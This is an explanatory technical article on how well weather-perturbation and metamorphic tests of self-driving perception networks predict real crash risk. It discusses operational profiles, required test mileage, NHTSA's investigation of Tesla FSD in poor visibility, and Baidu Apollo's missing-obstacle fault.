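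The real-weather drives began 70 m earlier than the synthetic test, but the failures came roughly 160 to 275 m into the street, well beyond the part that the synthetic test had skipped. The synthetic perturbation added only the drops, while real raindrops come with other changes, such as a wet road and different light. Wet ground alone made the network fail twice in three drives.

Synthetic glare was a better guide. The original network failed with it from severity 3 upwards and also failed every drive into the real sun, so the perturbations have some use as stand-ins for weather. But the highest synthetic severity is only the worst case within the range a tester has programmed, and an ordinary wet day can lie outside that range. The failure rate in real rain can therefore exceed the worst-case failure rate over synthetic raindrops.

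### What the retraining leaves open

The results are good evidence that average-case training can remove failures in conditions that weren't found by searching for the network's weaknesses. The training perturbations didn't have to match the weather closely, and nothing in the list reproduces wet ground.

These results don't show how the same training affects worst-case performance. On ImageNet, training on random rotations and shifts barely improved worst-case accuracy. The retrained network might likewise do well in most weather but still fail under a few of the 15 perturbations that made the original fail. Lambertenghi and colleagues report no road tests of the retrained network with synthetic perturbations. Repeating the 36 drives at severity 5 with this network would take about 40 minutes of driving and show how many of the 15 failures remain.

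The team also did not train a network on the most harmful settings, as Engstrom and colleagues did with the worst of ten settings and Shen and colleagues did with the worst severity. For most of these perturbations the worst severity offline is 5, so Shen and colleagues' method would mainly mean training on severity 5 instead of a random mix. Driving such a network in the same four conditions would not show whether it is better, because the network trained on the random mix already completed all 12 drives. A useful comparison needs a test that the network trained on the random mix sometimes fails, such as a search for the most harmful combinations of perturbation and severity on a street that neither network has seen.

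## What failure rates say about crash risk on public roads

The Passat's original network failed in mud, sun glare and rain, but how many crashes such failures would cause depends on how often cars meet these conditions and on what happens after a failure. In a simple model, crash risk is a sum over driving conditions:

risk per mile = Σ (share of miles in the condition) × (failures per mile in it) × (chance that a failure there ends in a crash)

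The shares of miles make up the operational profile, a record of how often each condition occurs where the vehicle is used. A metamorphic test helps estimate only the middle factor, failures per mile.

A violation rate is only indirectly related even to that factor. A camera that takes 30 images per second records 3,600 of them per mile at 30 mph. If 0.1% of these images caused a violation, the model would have 3.6 violations per mile, nearly all of them harmless. In the Passat study, offline error correlated only loosely with failed drives (0.56), even on a single street. Real bad weather may also differ from synthetic bad weather.

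### Two models in three kinds of weather

Suppose that a car drives 90% of its miles in clear weather, 9% in rain and 1% in fog. Two hypothetical models have these failure rates per 1,000 miles:

| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Equal-weight average | Worst condition | Weighted by miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 7.0 | 20 | 0.38 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 2.2 | 5 | 0.59 |

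Model A would fail about a third less often on the road, even though model B does much better on the equal-weight average and in the worst condition.

A is better only in clear weather, an advantage that a metamorphic test can easily miss. DeepRoad's rule, for example, does not count errors that the model already makes on the clear image. Even if DeepRoad's results matched the table exactly, a tester who ran only rain and fog tests would find no condition in which A is better.

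Small changes in the other two factors reverse the ranking. If fog replaced enough clear weather to make up more than 2.4% of miles, B would have fewer failures. If a failure in fog were more than 2.4 times as likely to end in a crash as a failure in other weather, B would have fewer crashes even with fog at 1% of miles. That could well be true, because a person supervising the car also sees less in fog, though lower speeds would make a crash less likely.

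### When an attacker chooses the condition

An attacker can't summon fog, but might be able to produce a similar effect by smearing something over the camera. Suppose attackers impose the worst condition on a share *a* of all miles. The failure rate per 1,000 miles is then

(1 − a) × (rate weighted by miles) + a × (rate in the worst condition)

If attackers control 0.1% of miles, A has 0.40 failures and B has 0.59. B has fewer failures than A once attackers control more than 1.4% of miles.

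Attackers can also choose where to strike. If they choose only places where a failure is 100 times as likely to end in a crash, such as a bend with oncoming traffic, B has the lower crash risk once they control about one mile in 7,000. The worst-case failure rate therefore matters more for crash risk when attacks are frequent or well placed, but tests on images can't measure how frequent attacks are.

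### Weighting failures by how often their inputs occur

For image classifiers, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, combine the first two factors into one estimate:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
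2. Estimate λ_i, the share of inputs in cell i that the classifier gets wrong.
3. Estimate Op_i, the probability that an input met in use falls into cell i.
4. Calculate λ = Σ Op_i λ_i, the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong.

The share λ_i resembles the failing share p(x), but it compares the classifier's output with the correct label rather than with its earlier output. Zhao and colleagues note that comparing with the earlier output would give a perfect score to a classifier that answers "dog" to every image. DeepRoad's rule has the same weakness.

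The method was applied to several datasets, including points in a square, which stood in for a simple classification task, and two sets of small images.

| Dataset | Error on ordinary test set | Cells weighted equally | Cells weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Weighting by use raised the estimate for the points, because the classifier made most of its errors near the middle of the square, where points were most common. The same weighting cut the MNIST estimate to about a third and barely changed the CIFAR-10 estimate. An equal-weight average can therefore be too high, too low or about right, and nobody can tell which without the usage profile.

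The image results are rough. Zhao and colleagues evaluated the most common cells of a compressed version of the data and report no uncertainty for these estimates. They also assumed that the dataset reflects how often each kind of image occurs in use, which they admit is often false because developers tend to collect balanced training data so that a model does well in every category.

Unlabeled recordings of ordinary driving could supply the profile for a car. The number of cells is a bigger obstacle, because it grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing only the most common cells, such as those covering 99% of use, and assuming that the classifier always fails in the rest. But the estimate can then never fall below 1% per input, which at 30 images per second is a failure every 3.3 seconds on average. Alternatively, they suggest assigning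 the untested cells the average failure rate of the tested ones, which is risky for driving because a model may perform worst in rare conditions.

A tester could use much broader categories of driving conditions, such as light rain at dusk or dense fog by day, and take the frequency of each from weather records and vehicle logs. That would leave few enough categories to sum over, but the failure rate within each would still depend on which versions of rain or fog the tester generates.

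The profile can also guide the search for failures. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that testers who ignore it may waste their budget on failures that are unrealistic or that users will hardly ever meet, and proposes looking for harmful inputs that are relatively likely to occur. This makes sense for reducing accidents but less for security, since an attacker may deliberately pick a rare input that the developer never tested.

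### How many miles without a crash?

A developer could avoid the sum by driving enough miles to measure the crash rate directly. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, estimate how many miles that would take, using New York City's taxis as the human benchmark. The taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes that caused death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles.

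If serious crashes are random and independent, and an automated car has them at the same rate as the taxis, the chance that it drives m million miles without one is e^(−m/134). This chance falls to 5% at m = 401.4, so a developer who has seen no serious crash in 401.4 million miles can say with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as the taxis. For 99% confidence, the distance is 617.1 million miles.

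One hundred test cars, each driving 70,000 miles a year like an average taxi, would need 57 years to cover 401.4 million miles. Koopman and Wagner call these distances optimistic. The distances are sufficient only if the test drives are representative, and a single serious crash during testing would lengthen them. The human standard is also uncertain, because seven crashes are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from one per 65 million miles to one per 335 million.

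Test drives also provide the least evidence about rare weather. If 1% of the 401.4 million miles were in fog, that would be 4 million miles. A car with no serious crash in those miles could still average one every 1.3 million miles in fog, 100 times the taxis' average rate. Testing with synthetic fog costs far less than driving those miles, but it measures failures, not crashes. At 0.38 failures per 1,000 miles, model A would match the taxis' average rate only if at most one failure in about 51,000 ended in death or serious injury. The 36 failed camera drives of the Passat, on one street at 20 km/h, can't show whether one failure in 51,000 or one in 500 would end that way.

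Koopman and Wagner recommend fault injection (deliberately feeding a system corrupted data) because, in their experience, it often finds defects that extensive field testing has missed. Metamorphic tests can be useful for the same reason, and a developer can repair a fault without knowing how often it would have caused a crash.

### Tesla's crashes in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires a person to supervise it. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating FSD after four reported crashes in conditions that reduce visibility, such as glare, fog and airborne dust.

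By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and announced that it would also examine six more incidents that might be related (NHTSA, 2026). In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* gave the number of vehicles covered as about 3.2 million and mentioned no recall resulting from this investigation.

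FSD allegedly fails to detect when its vision has become unreliable and fails to warn the driver properly. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. This alleged defect concerns the last factor of the sum as much as the middle one, because a timely warning lets the driver prevent a failure from becoming a crash. A test of steering angles doesn't measure whether a system detects impaired vision or warns the driver.

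The failures also seem to differ in kind from those that metamorphic steering tests count. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A model can rear-end another car even when its steering angle stays within every tolerance.

We can't calculate a crash rate from nine crashes among millions of vehicles, because the number of miles driven with FSD in fog or glare is missing. The count is also probably too low. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that, in NHTSA's view, could have led to under-reporting. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, a car sends Tesla no data if a crash destroys its communication system, so the most serious crashes may be undercounted.

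Attributing a crash to poor visibility is difficult even when there is video. Digital Trends describes a Tesla that hit a parked police car late one night in October 2026, at a California road closure marked by flares and emergency lights. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that anything had impaired the car's cameras.

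### What the regulator asked Tesla for

In July 2026 the regulator sent Tesla a long list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with a deadline in August. Several of them correspond to parts of the risk sum:

| Part of the sum | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Miles driven | monthly mileage since July 2024, by vehicle model and driving mode |
| Failures | how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare |
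| Harm after a failure | time between alert and disengagement; reasons for changes to the alerts |
| Crash rate | expected and actual reduction from each update |

The request for mileage doesn't require a breakdown by weather, so even a complete answer would leave the number of miles driven in fog unknown unless NHTSA combined it with weather records or vehicle logs. Total mileage accumulates quickly in a fleet of this size. In a post quoted in the letter, Tesla claims that its cars worldwide drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that rate, they would cover Koopman and Wagner's 401.4 million miles in about two days, but the figure doesn't separate FSD from manual driving.

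For conditions that vary in severity, NHTSA asks for physical measures such as visibility range or fog density. These are more useful than the Passat study's five severity levels because weather stations can record how often visibility falls below a given distance. In the same letter, NHTSA also asks about a 2024 change that turned a degraded-vision warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. Such a change could increase crashes even if the system's failure rate stayed the same.

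The letter's request for all tests and simulations related to the alleged defect would include perturbation failure rates if Tesla has any, though it doesn't mention them specifically.

Tesla's own figures don't provide the missing information. By its analysis, an update to the system that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes from November 2026 in which Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. The notes omit the mileage and the mix of weather behind this number. The overall rate could fall 25-fold without any improvement in fog if fog accounted for less than 4% of critical interventions before the update.

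### Baidu's missing obstacles and the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Eight days earlier, a team of software testers had reported a fault that they found through metamorphic testing in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. They later presented their results as relevant to the crash.

The testers added random points outside the drivable area to recorded LiDAR frames. Such points could represent dust, insects or sensor noise, and they shouldn't make an obstacle on the road disappear. They counted a violation whenever Apollo detected fewer obstacles after the points were added. They used 1,000 frames for each number of added points.

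| Added points | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition increased the total by less than 1%. Baidu confirmed the error the day after the crash.

Each frame received one random set of points at each level, so these are average-case rates. They may understate how often obstacles vanished, because a false detection could offset a missing one in the count. The 2.7% is not the chance that a car running Apollo overlooks a pedestrian, because the tests left out radar and the part of Apollo that tracks obstacles from frame to frame. Either might have made up for an obstacle missed in a single frame. The testers also had no data on how often stray points of this kind occur in traffic.

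The connection to the Uber crash is weak. The testers had no access to Uber's software, and the two systems shared only the type of LiDAR sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The tests found a different fault in Apollo, in which obstacles vanished from the data. That fault was real, but a faster reply from Baidu would not have changed what Uber's car did.

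### Standards, and a way to test the link

Under ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise even when no part has broken, developers are expected to identify conditions, such as glare, that could trigger dangerous behaviour, and to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Perturbation tests can help find these conditions, but judging the remaining risk also requires estimates of how often vehicles encounter them and how much harm could result.

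In July 2026, China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for cars that drive themselves under set conditions. It takes effect in July 2027. According to Digital Trends, manufacturers must set up safety assurance processes, meet performance requirements for responding to hazards, and have outside organisations run confirmatory tests. The Digital Trends summary includes no limit on failures under altered images.

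DeepTest, DeepRoad, the corruption benchmarks and the Passat study don't compare their failure rates with crash rates in traffic. A regulator with the data that NHTSA requested could start by running the same perturbation tests on several versions of a driving system. It could then check whether versions with lower failure rates also crash less often per mile in the weather that the tests simulate.

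Comparing the crash rates of two versions in one kind of weather would take many more crashes than NHTSA has listed. Suppose one version crashes half as often as the other over the same number of miles. An analyst would need about 70 crashes in total, all in that weather, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Near misses and driver interventions are more common, so they would give an answer sooner, but someone would first have to show that they rise and fall with crashes.
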